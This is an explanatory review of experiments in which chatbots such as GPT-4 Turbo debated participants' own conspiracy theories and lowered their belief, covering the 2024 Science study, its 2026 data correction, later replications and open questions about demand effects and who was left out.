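# Reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogue with AI: the experiments and what they imply for model specifications

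## What are conspiracy beliefs, and why were they thought to resist facts?

A conspiracy theory is a claim that people have secretly coordinated to bring about an event or to hide the truth about it. Some people hold that the United States government faked the 1969 moon landing; others hold that someone has already found a cure for cancer and is keeping it from the public. More than half of Americans believe that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy, according to Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*. New theories can spread within days. After a gunman allegedly tried to storm the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026, the pollster YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans, and one in four took the attack for a staged event, as Moore (2026) reported in *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure...*

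A few such claims are true. From the 1950s the CIA gave LSD to people without their knowledge in a programme called MK Ultra, and for decades tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and disease. Some psychologists, including Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) in *Reasons to Believe*, define the term to exclude plots that have become public knowledge, but anyone who suspected MK Ultra before the government admitted to it was still right. A good correction should therefore lower belief in false theories without lowering belief in true ones, rather than make people less suspicious in general.

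Past estimates put the share of Americans who believe conspiracy theories as high as 50 per cent, according to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The number depends a good deal on the question. In Verasight's *Do people believe hidden plots shape major events?* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, 30 per cent agreed that hidden plots produce many important events, and another third took no side. By either estimate, many ordinary people hold these mistaken views. Conspiracy beliefs differ from delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that are symptoms of mental illness, so findings about conspiracy believers may not apply to people who have delusions.

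### Two accounts of why people believe

Psychologists have mostly explained conspiracy belief by the psychological needs it meets. A theory about a plot offers certainty by giving a confusing event a cause. It offers a sense of control, since a person who feels powerless at least knows who is to blame. It can make believers feel unusual, among the few who have seen through the official story. It also protects the image of a group, for example by blaming its defeat on the other side's cheating. Douglas and colleagues collected a fair amount of support for this account. In experiments, conspiracy belief rises when people feel unable to control what happens to them and falls when researchers restore their sense of control. People on the losing side of a political contest also seem more inclined to it than those on the winning side.

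This view makes it easy to conclude that facts won't change believers' minds. If a belief supports someone's sense of security, giving it up would be a loss to them whether or not it is true. So they defend it through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accepting welcome evidence unchecked. Conspiracy theories are also hard to refute because conspirators are supposed to cover their tracks, so a lack of evidence fits the theory, and anyone who argues against the theory may be part of the conspiracy.

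Many studies have tested whether frustrated psychological needs lead to conspiracy belief, but the links they found are weak. Biddlestone and colleagues pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found average correlations between 0.14 and 0.16. A correlation of that size accounts for two or three per cent of the variation in belief from one person to the next. The links were weaker still in experiments, which are the studies that can show whether a frustrated need causes a belief. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* analysed four yearly waves of a New Zealand survey and found that lower feelings of control and belonging came before rises in conspiracy belief, but so did a stronger sense of meaning in life.

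Nearly all of this research concerns why people adopt conspiracy theories, which also leaves a gap in the argument, because someone might adopt a theory for comfort and still drop it after hearing a good rebuttal. It is also doubtful that the theories provide comfort. Douglas and colleagues found that reading them tends to leave people feeling less in control, although they warn that the participants in those experiments were mostly students and survey panelists who did not already believe the theories.

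Costello and colleagues favoured a different explanation, the reasoning account, which holds that most people want their beliefs to be true and reason tolerably well. Those who believe a false conspiracy theory have either not thought it through or not yet seen good enough counterevidence. Consistent with this, people who score lower on tests of analytic thinking endorse more conspiracy theories. Some early experiments seemed to provide stronger evidence, because participants endorsed fewer theories after working through text in a hard-to-read typeface, which was meant to slow them down and make them think. But according to *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, other researchers tried to replicate the link with analytic thinking and failed. Neither account had strong evidence when the first AI experiments began.

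The two explanations predict different results when a believer talks with someone who has the facts. If the belief meets a need, then changing the believer's mind with facts, however good, "should be virtually impossible", as Costello and colleagues put it. The people who care most about the conspiracy theory should change their minds least, and anyone who does change should drift back to the old belief, because the need is still there. If the believer has only lacked a good rebuttal, then a good rebuttal should work, and it should work better when it addresses that person's own reasons. The change should also last, because the believer has learned something new.

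### How researchers measure a change of mind

To test predictions like these, researchers need a measure of belief and a fair comparison. The experiments with AI mostly measure belief by having participants read a statement of the theory and rate how confident they are that it is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

Belief ratings drift by themselves, so asking the same people again after a conversation isn't enough to show that it changed their minds. Someone who marks 95 on Monday may mark 88 on Tuesday without having learned anything. Researchers therefore compare a treatment group, which has the conversation being tested, with a control group, which goes through the same procedure without it. In the 2024 experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI, but about topics such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Researchers randomly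 assign people to the groups so that the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and even traits nobody measured. If belief then falls further in the treatment group, by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

A person who has just heard arguments against a theory can guess what the researchers are hoping for and may say they believe the theory less to please them. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and a control group that talks about pets does not remove it.

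Studies also use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are (*g* includes a small adjustment for small samples). If belief falls by 12 points in the treatment group and by 2 in the control group, and the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect size is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A study that admits only people who rate their theory above 50 will have scores that are closer together, so the same 10-point difference will give a larger *d* than it would in a sample of the general public.

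### Corrections before AI

Before chatbots, attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs usually gave everyone the same fixed message, and they had little effect. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* (Stasielowicz, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a statistical average over many studies. It covered 273 effect sizes from 56 samples with 27,996 participants and found an average effect of *g* = 0.16, which is a drop of about three points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. Stasielowicz compared this to dimming a light rather than switching it off, in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*.

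Even that figure is uncertain. Stasielowicz rated 82 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because participants can easily guess the purpose. Most researchers also measured belief only straight after the message. The effect varied a lot between messages, and could exceed 0.3 for those that checked specific factual claims and addressed the same beliefs the researchers then measured.

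O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, reviewed 25 studies, excluding any on people with psychiatric conditions, and found that only about half of the interventions changed belief. One experiment in the review compared three kinds of counterargument with a control group, and all three had small effects. Pointing out factual errors had the largest effect (*d* = 0.27), followed by ridiculing believers (0.20) and appealing to empathy by describing the harm that conspiracy theories do (0.10).

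The large effects in the review, up to *d* = 1.3, came mostly from inoculation, in which people see a weakened version of a conspiracy argument and its rebuttal before they encounter the full argument. This may protect people who have not yet heard a theory, but it is of little use to someone who has believed one for years. Warning people that someone was about to try to change their minds also removed most of the benefit.

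Costello and colleagues suspected that fixed messages did little to change believers' minds because they addressed the wrong points. Two people may both think there was a plot to kill Kennedy, one after years of studying the path of the bullets and the other because Jack Ruby shot Oswald two days after the assassination, before any trial. A leaflet about ballistics may trouble the first but will not persuade the second, and may leave him more convinced that the official side is dodging the question. Committed believers also tend to know a great deal about their subject, much of it wrong or misread, so a sceptical friend who tries to argue usually runs out of answers first. Many of the earlier studies recruited online workers at random instead of seeking out believers, so some participants would have had little belief to lose.

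So the failure of past corrections could not settle which account was right, because the needs account predicts that corrections will fail and the reasoning account predicts that weak ones will. Distinguishing the two required testing a strong correction.

Researchers have also disagreed about how well corrections work on false claims about science, such as myths about vaccines. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis whose abstract called attempts to debunk such claims "on average, not successful", with *d* = 0.11 in the corrected version. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this near-zero figure came from pooling how far a correction lowers the false belief, counted as positive, with how much of the belief remains, counted as negative. Simmons (2025) had already made the point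 in *Meaningless Means #4* with the example of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet did nothing. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that by debunking they had meant eliminating the false belief altogether, and that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect". They also argued that pooling evened out opposite publication biases in the two kinds of study. Their own figure for the correction effect alone is *d* = 0.39. Corrections of scientific misinformation do lower false belief modestly, but a good part of it remains.

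### What a chatbot changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make a different sort of correction possible because they are trained on an enormous amount of text, including text about obscure theories, and can fit each reply to what a person has just typed. Costello and colleagues asked participants to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then put the answers in the system prompt of OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model gets before a conversation and that the user does not normally see. This one also told the model to argue against the theory. With other instructions, the model would have talked about something else or argued for the theory, so any finding about conversations with AI depends partly on what the researchers wrote in the system prompt.

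A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. People bring false beliefs to chatbots outside experiments too, and a model can agree, argue or avoid the subject. Each response can affect what people go on to believe, so the developer has to decide in advance which one the model should give.

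## What did the 2024 experiments do and find?

Costello and colleagues needed people who already believed a conspiracy theory, and had to argue with each of them about their own version of it. They recruited Americans online through CloudResearch Connect, a pool of paid survey-takers, and set quotas to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Study 1 ran over four days in January 2024. Study 2 followed in two waves, in late February and early March, with a few changes to the procedure. They also ran a much smaller test on participants from Lucid, a supplier whose participants mostly answer non-academic surveys and tend to pay less attention.

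### Turning a person's own theory into a rating

A session took about half an hour, most of it spent on questions. The first question was why the person was taking the survey. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers for coherence, and the researchers turned away people with poor scores because the experiment would not work with automated programs or people unwilling to write.

In Study 1, participants next rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the moon landing hoax and the murder of Princess Diana, and then did an unrelated task. The researchers then asked them to describe a significant conspiracy theory that they found credible and compelling. They followed up by asking what evidence or events had convinced the person, and how that evidence fitted with the usual explanation. The theory that a participant described is the focal conspiracy.

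GPT-4 Turbo then condensed each answer into one sentence. The researchers instructed it to write a plain assertion that the participant would agree with, without calling it a conspiracy theory or passing judgement on it. Participants rated their belief in this sentence before and after the conversation. This let the researchers measure everyone on one scale while participants could name any theory they believed, including those that no standard questionnaire lists.

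The researchers excluded people who named no real conspiracy theory, people who rated their belief in their theory below 50, and people whose theory the AI had summarised inaccurately. The first group was by far the largest, at about one in five of those who completed the opening questions in Study 1. All three exclusions were based on answers given before the conversation, so they should not have biased the comparison, but they mean that the results describe people who already leaned towards belief.

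In 2026 the researchers found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently. Their public dataset, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which they updated that September, gives corrected samples of 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these, 2,044 gave ratings before and after the conversation, compared with 2,190 participants in the original article. The effects and percentages quoted from the study are still those first published in 2024. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers report that the corrected results match them in direction, statistical significance and size.

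In Study 1, 72 per cent of participants described and endorsed a theory, more than earlier surveys would suggest. The researchers suspected that rating 15 theories at the start had suggested ideas to participants. For Study 2 they dropped the list and used a more neutral question, which explained that some theories attribute events to secret plans and asked whether the participant found any of them credible. They also disabled pasting to prevent participants from using a chatbot to write their answers. This time 65 per cent named and endorsed a theory.

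### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

The researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI. They then randomly assigned 60 per cent to the treatment group and 40 per cent to the control group.

In the treatment group, the system prompt contained the participant's conspiracy theory and their rating of it. The participant's reasons for believing the theory served as the opening message, so the model's first reply addressed the argument they had just typed. The researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was unsupported, working from the participant's own reasoning and using simple language. They supplied no list of facts and prescribed no tactics, and the model had no internet access.

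Three rounds of conversation followed, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers set no limit on the length of the model's replies, which often ran to hundreds of words with headings and lists. Each reply appeared all at once after a loading screen. Participants probably read much more than they wrote, as visitors do on DebunkBot, a public website that offers the same kind of conversation. Dollman (2025) found in *Debunkbot Analysis* that most of the chatbot's messages there were longer than 400 words, while most of the visitors' were shorter than 50.

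Dollman also tried the chatbot himself, on the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He found its tone friendly, like customer service, and its replies a little evasive about specifics. It mostly reacted to whatever he raised, and he got its best answer by asking for the strongest piece of evidence against his theory. This suggests that a more forceful version of the treatment might be possible, though one user's impression is weak evidence.

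People in the control group also had three rounds of conversation with the AI, on one of three subjects. Some discussed their experience of the American medical system and others discussed firefighters, with the model asking open questions. The rest debated whether cats or dogs make better pets, and the researchers told the model to disagree. The pet debate helps check whether simply arguing with a chatbot makes people less sure of things. The three control groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

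It is unclear whether telling people that they were talking to a machine made the dialogue more or less persuasive. Earlier research had mostly found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from AI. The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* raised the opposite possibility, that people may trust a machine because it seems neutral. But in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand said that the researchers had warned participants in a later experiment that the AI would try to talk them out of their theory, and the dialogue worked just as well.

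### One conversation from start to finish

The researchers put the conversations online, and Nieman Lab reprinted one with a participant who believed that aliens had recently appeared at a Miami shopping mall. The participant said that every police officer in the city seemed to have turned up, that the media blamed a fight among teenagers, and that there was a video of what looked like an alien. They wondered why so many officers would come out for a fight without weapons. GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one sentence, which said that aliens had been at the mall and that the media had misreported it as a fight among juveniles. The participant rated the sentence at 78.

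The chatbot first agreed that it was reasonable to ask about the police, then explained that forces often send many officers to a crowded place in case an incident gets worse. It said that the video might show a shadow or somebody in a costume, or that someone might have altered it, and that a real encounter with aliens would have drawn the attention of governments and scientists around the world.

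The participant was not immediately convinced and asked why every officer had to be there, why the place was so brightly lit, and why a photograph showed a figure surrounded by police if nobody was arrested. The chatbot answered each point. It said that police use strong lights to see what is going on, and that the figure could have been someone they held briefly and released. Finally, it cited Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is often the likeliest, and said that a misreported fight is much simpler than a secret alien visit. The participant agreed that it was perhaps an overblown fight after all.

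In the last round the chatbot praised the participant's curiosity and encouraged them to let evidence guide their conclusions. The participant wrote, "Pretty amazed you were able to change my mind by your responses", and then rated the theory at 12.

A fall of 66 points is far larger than the average, so this conversation is an unusually successful example. The chatbot offered little evidence, and no detail of the Miami incident beyond what the participant had supplied. It mainly gave an ordinary explanation for each thing that had seemed strange.

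The chatbot had more evidence to use against older theories, as the examples in the Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their...* (2024) show. One participant doubted that planes could have brought down the twin towers, because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot answered that the fuel reaches up to 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, at which steel loses its strength without melting. Another participant thought Lee Harvey Oswald was too poor a shot to have killed Kennedy. The chatbot replied that Oswald had been a sharpshooter in the Marines and had fired from only about 90 yards. A third believed that Princess Diana was killed so that Prince Charles could remarry. The chatbot pointed out that he did not remarry for another eight years. This reply is weaker, because a plotter could have waited.

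### How far belief fell

Belief fell much further in the treatment group than in the control group in both main studies.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 748 (corrected) | 1,346 (corrected) | 101 |
| Average belief before treatment | 83.6 | 80.7 | 87.8 |
| Fall in belief after treatment | 16.8 points more than control | 12.3 points more than control | 11.0 points (no control group) |
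| Effect size (*d*) | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The two main estimates are fairly precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 13.8 to 19.7 points in Study 1 and from 10.1 to 14.7 in Study 2. The difference between the estimates could come from chance or from any of the changes the researchers made between the studies. Even a 10-point effect is much larger than the roughly three points implied by Stasielowicz's average for earlier interventions (*g* = 0.16).

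The effect sizes somewhat exaggerate the gap. The 16.8-point difference gives a *d* of 1.15 because the standard deviation was about 15, and it was that small partly because the researchers excluded everyone whose belief was below 50. With a standard deviation of 20, the same difference would give 0.84. Comparing differences in points among people who already believed would be fairer, but few of the older studies allow it.

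Another possible problem is that participants explained their belief before giving the first rating. Writing out the reasons for a belief may change how strongly a person holds it, at least for the next few minutes. Study 1 allows a check on this, because 303 participants named a focal conspiracy that matched one of the 15 theories on the opening list, which they had rated before anyone asked them to explain it. On that earlier measure, belief fell by 12.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (*d* = 0.70). This effect is smaller than 16.8 points but still clear.

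The Lucid test is weaker evidence than the other two. Everyone in it had the treatment, so the 11 points are the difference between each person's ratings before and after, and some of that could be ordinary drift. In the main studies the control groups drifted down by 1.0 and 2.9 per cent, which suggests that drift accounts for only a small part. The test is also weak evidence for Costello and colleagues' suggestion that the method does not depend on attentive participants, because the analysis included only people who had passed the attention checks. Of the 901 people who entered, 211 passed, and 101 of those were analysed.

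### What "a 20 per cent reduction" means

The 20 per cent reduction in belief is relative to people's initial ratings, so it would take someone who began at 80 down to 64. The Decoder mistakenly reported a drop of 20 percentage points, which would have taken the same person to 60.

In the treatment group, belief fell by 21.4 per cent in Study 1 and 19.4 per cent in Study 2. Applied to the average starting ratings, these reductions give final ratings of about 66 and 65, on a scale where 75 meant "probably true". So the average participant went from rating the theory somewhat above "probably true" to leaning towards it without much conviction.

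Some people changed their minds much more than that. In Study 1, 27.4 per cent of the treatment group finished below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group, who chatted about pets or firefighters. The treatment therefore moved roughly one person in four below the midpoint. MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), described these people as having "disavowed" the conspiracy. That is too strong, because a person who went from 70 to 45 would count. Costello and colleagues more accurately wrote that these participants had become uncertain.

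Nearly three quarters of the treatment group did not cross the midpoint. Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, told the Los Angeles Times that most participants held on to their theory even after a polite and well-informed rebuttal, which he took as a sign of "more resistance" than openness. He is right that most kept their theory, but if conspiracy beliefs were as closed to evidence as the needs account implies, an eight-minute text conversation should have had almost no effect.

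Averages also don't show how much individual responses vary, and Dollman's data from the DebunkBot website give some idea of the spread. Of the visitors who finished and shared their data, 61 per cent ended less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent ended more certain. The most common pattern, at 9 per cent, was to rate their certainty at 100 both before and after. These visitors had chosen to come to the site and were unusually well educated, two thirds were Democrats, and Dollman suspects that some were trolling. Without a control group, there is no way to tell how many of the 17 per cent became more certain because of the conversation.

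### Who moved more, and who moved less

The subject of the theory made little difference. Costello and colleagues grouped the focal conspiracies by topic and found a significant reduction in belief for 11 of the 12 most common topics. Belief fell even in politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 for the COVID-19 pandemic. The differences between topics could be due to chance, though many of the groups were so small that the analysis may have missed real differences.

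All of those theories concerned events that could have been covered in the model's training data. To test the method on a new event, the researchers ran another experiment in the week after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and helped the AI find credible information about the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, belief in theories about the attempt fell by 6 or 7 points. That is about half the drop in Study 2.

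In Study 2 the researchers asked participants how important their theory was to their beliefs and their understanding of the world. The effect was smaller for people who rated their theory as more important. Among those who gave the highest rating it was 5.8 points, compared with an average of 12 to 17. The confidence interval for that group is wide, from 0.3 to 11.4, so the effect could be close to nothing or not far below the average. This partly supports the needs account, which correctly predicts a smaller effect for these people but seems to be wrong that they cannot be persuaded.

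The effect of the AI dialogue did not vary reliably with general conspiratorial thinking, which the researchers measured by participants' average rating of the 15 theories on the opening list. Those in the top tenth endorsed nearly all of the theories, and their belief in the focal conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points more than in the control group.

When the researchers tested age, race, gender, education, politics, religiosity, experience with AI and trust together, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger effects. This makes sense, because someone who thinks the chatbot is biased, or that official investigations are corrupt, has a reason to discount what the chatbot says. But low trust did not cancel the effect. Rand told Nieman Lab that the method "still works even for people who strongly distrust AI".

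That claim rests partly on a causal forest, a machine-learning technique that estimates how much each person would respond given all their traits at once. For people with minimal trust in AI, the typical estimated fall in belief was 9.8 points. Across all the groups that the researchers examined, the estimates ranged from falls of 6.6 to 20.5 points, and none showed a rise. The size of the effect in the most extreme groups is uncertain. For people who called their theory extremely important, the causal forest gave a typical fall of 9.7 points, while the simpler analysis gave 5.8. It is safer to conclude only that their belief fell less than other people's.

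None of these comparisons covers the most committed believers. The participants were paid survey-takers. Costello and colleagues note that they did not specifically recruit people active in conspiracy groups or events, and they thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

### Were the chatbot's claims true?

A chatbot told to persuade people might make things up, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker. The checker assessed 128 factual claims from example conversations about each of the 11 main groups of theories, rating 127 true and one misleading. The checker found no liberal or conservative bias in any of the claims.

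This is a good result, but the check was small. One person rated 128 claims from a handful of the more than a thousand conversations. Even in a random sample, one bad claim in 128 would be compatible with a true rate of bad claims of up to about 4 per cent. Accurate claims also don't necessarily settle the question. In the Miami conversation, the chatbot mostly offered conjecture about what might have happened, which a fact-checker can neither confirm nor refute.

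A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, and the model was still instructed to talk them out of believing it. In Study 2, GPT-4 Turbo rated how plausible each theory was. It rated 1.2 per cent of them, fewer than 20, as highly plausible, and all of these were real. Belief among those participants rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, and Rand told the Los Angeles Times that the AI "was essentially following facts". But with so few people, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result doesn't establish whether the chatbot strengthened or weakened belief in real conspiracies.

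For theories in the next most plausible group, a mixture of true statements and harmless suspicions, belief fell by 5.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. For the least plausible theories, which made up 30 per cent of the total, it fell by 16.3 points. So the conversations reduced belief in far-fetched theories more than in reasonable ones, as a good correction should. However, the same model both rated the theories and argued against them. It may argue less well against theories it rates as plausible, in which case belief in a false theory that it wrongly rated as plausible would also have fallen little.

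## Do the 2024 results hold up after the 2026 correction?

*Science* published the experiments on 13 September 2024, and in February 2026 the journal's publisher awarded Costello, Pennycook and Rand its Newcomb Cleveland Prize for the article. By May the researchers had learned that some of the article's numbers were hard to reproduce from their public data. They investigated, found two faults and told the journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In June *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem while a journal investigates, without retracting the article.

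### What was wrong, and what changed

One fault was that the code behind the published numbers did not always follow the article's screening rules. The other was in the public data file, where, according to Phelan, an error in merging code had added rows that did not belong. An outsider who downloaded the file and ran the right analysis could therefore get different numbers from those in the article.

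On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data. The new files record how each response was screened and which attempt the researchers kept when someone took the survey more than once.

| | First reported, 2024 | Corrected, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,190 | 2,094 after screening, of whom 2,044 gave ratings both before and after |
| Average fall in belief | about 20 per cent | about 20 per cent |
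| Effect after two months | still present | still present |

The public summary of the correction gives the main result only in this rounded form. A ledger on Zenodo, another open archive, lists the detailed changes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand still cited the original effect sizes of 1.15 and 0.79 in *Just the Facts* (November 2026), without saying whether the correction had changed them.

A large change in the results would be surprising, because the main calculations use the same statistical method as before and the sample is at most 7 per cent smaller. In the original figures, belief fell by about 14 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, averaged over the two studies. If the correction only removed people, and the conversation had lowered belief by as much as 50 points among them, the difference for everyone else would still be about 11 points. This is only a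 rough guide, because the correction may also have added people or changed some records.

As of early December 2026, *Science* did not appear to have announced the outcome of its evaluation or published a formal correction. In June Costello told Retraction Watch that "None of the findings or conclusions will change". He may well be right, but he was speaking about his own paper before the journal had finished checking it. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said the episode showed why journals should rerun an article's analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting it.

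### Results from other participants

Reanalysing data from the same participants can't show whether the effect would appear in different people. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth. This is encouraging, but he gave no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller test by a Dutch and German team. The team preregistered the study and recruited British and American adults with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic and then debated it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A control group talked to the model about the fire service.

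Among participants who knew they were debating an AI, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group (*d* = 0.63). About 12 per cent of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the control group. The effect was smaller than in 2024, when belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest this is because their participants had more at stake personally. About 15 per cent of the 2024 participants discussed the Kennedy assassination, which is more than 60 years old and affects few people's lives today.

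The original researchers have also run the experiment again. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, which had 903 participants and used the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell 13.1 points more than in the control group. The data are new, so the faults in the 2024 files can't explain this result, but the researchers may have repeated mistakes in their method. Together, the new experiments suggest an immediate effect of roughly 8 to 13 points, depending on who takes part and what they believe.

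Dollman called his analysis of DebunkBot visitors a replication, but it can't confirm the 2024 numbers because it has no control group and uses none of the experiments' data. The people he analyzed were also self-selected. More than 30,000 people visited the site in its first few months, and the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. About a third of those who finished did not let researchers use their data, and Dollman pointed out that people this wary are the ones researchers would most like to study.

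### Did people really change their minds?

Even with perfect data, part of the fall in belief could be a demand effect, which the control conversations do not rule out. The researchers have since tested for this directly.

In the first study of *Just the Facts*, the researchers told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If people were trying to please the researchers, making the aim explicit should have produced a larger fall in belief. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, compared with 10.9 points among the 333 people who had the usual instructions. The test could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so the result is evidence against a large demand effect but not a small one. A warning may also put people on their guard, which could in principle have cancelled out a wish to please.

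Research on other kinds of online study is also reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports an experiment in which about 750 people decided how much of a dollar to send to another participant. After seeing a hint, 57 per cent of one group thought the researchers expected generosity, compared with 14 per cent of those who saw no hint. That group gave only about three cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants had to give away money to please the researchers, whereas lowering a belief rating costs nothing, so people may be more willing to please them with a rating.

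Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that demand effects are not a serious problem in anonymous online studies. Their experiments, run in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, provide some indirect support. One group read a list of known facts about the event, which would also have hinted at what the researchers hoped for, yet belief fell by about 6 points more among those who talked with the AI. The dialogue also did not raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, which it might have done if participants were simply being agreeable. However, there was hardly an official explanation to trust at the time, so that result may not mean much.

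Another worry is that people give up a detail but keep the theory. The sentence that participants rated often included their own evidence. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave might learn that the flag hung from a rod. They could then lower their rating of a sentence about the waving flag while still thinking the landing was fake. *Just the Facts* tested this by having the AI leave participants' evidence out of the sentence. Belief fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as with the usual wording.

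They also asked another group to rate the theory before explaining the evidence for it, because explaining a belief might change the rating. Belief in that group fell by 10.3 points, almost the same as under the usual procedure. This is stronger evidence than the partial check in the 2024 study. But all these measures are self-reports, and none shows whether people who rate a theory lower also stop reading about it or repeating it to friends.

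Dropout could also mislead if people annoyed by the chatbot closed the window, because those who stayed would be the most open to persuasion. In the corrected 2024 data, only 50 of the 2,094 people who passed screening lack a complete pair of ratings, too few to make much difference. The problem was more visible in the second study of *Just the Facts*, where 5.1 per cent of the people who debated their theory left before the final rating, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. When Costello and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the effect was still 12.5 points. Some of the 18 people who left the debate may have become more certain, but even if all their ratings had risen by 20 points, the average fall in the debate group would have been about 13 points instead of 14.6.

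### Whom the experiments left out

Both the 2024 researchers and Ballot and colleagues excluded people who rated their theory below 50. This makes sense for a study of believers, although people picked for their high ratings tend to give lower ones the second time. That drop seems to be small, since belief in the control group fell by only 1.4 points in the second study of *Just the Facts*.

Dollman objected to the cutoff for a different reason. He argued that nothing special happens at 50, since a fall from 40 to 20 halves a belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the Earth is flat is also badly mistaken, but would have been excluded from the experiments. There is some evidence that such people can change their minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026)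 recruited nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and found that an AI could lower or raise their belief, depending on its instructions.

For people who are unsure, though, a lower rating is not always better. DebunkBot also invites visitors to name a point on which they disagree with experts, and Dollman said he was 55 per cent sure that ketogenic diets, which cut out most carbohydrates, have benefits beyond reducing calories. The chatbot argued with him as if he were certain of something absurd. He suggested that it should instead try to bring a person's confidence into line with the evidence, which would sometimes mean arguing less. The 2024 system prompt did not ask for this, so the experiments show that the chatbot can lower belief but give little evidence on whether it would stop once a person's confidence matched the evidence.

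Participants were also mostly paid Americans, and the census quotas did not cover every trait. In *Just the Facts*, 56 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 36 per cent of American adults aged 25 and over, and 45 per cent were Christian, compared with 62 per cent. The researchers found no demographic trait that consistently changed the effect. Women's beliefs fell by 8 points more than men's in one experiment, but not in the other three they checked. Many of these comparisons are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences. Ballot and colleagues extended the test only to Britain, so it is still unclear whether the method works in countries where, for instance, people have better reasons to distrust official accounts.

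Payment probably matters more than education or religion. Survey-takers finish a conversation to get paid, while most visitors to DebunkBot left early. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of completing a conversation, but they provide little evidence about how many people would complete one without pay.

The most serious gap concerns people whose social lives depend on a conspiracy theory. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told the magazine Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their families, religions and political groups, and that we should not expect information alone to change those beliefs much. McKay and Trippas, in an October 2024 article on PsyPost, likewise doubted that chatbots would help people "for whom conspiracy is community".

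*Just the Facts* tried to test this by asking participants whether friends and family had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter whose friends and family agreed most, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group, compared with an average of 13.1, although the overall trend towards smaller effects with more agreement could be chance. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has published an experiment by the same group of researchers in which debunking substantially reduced belief among 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. So facts can change beliefs that are tied to a person's identity or shared by the people around them.

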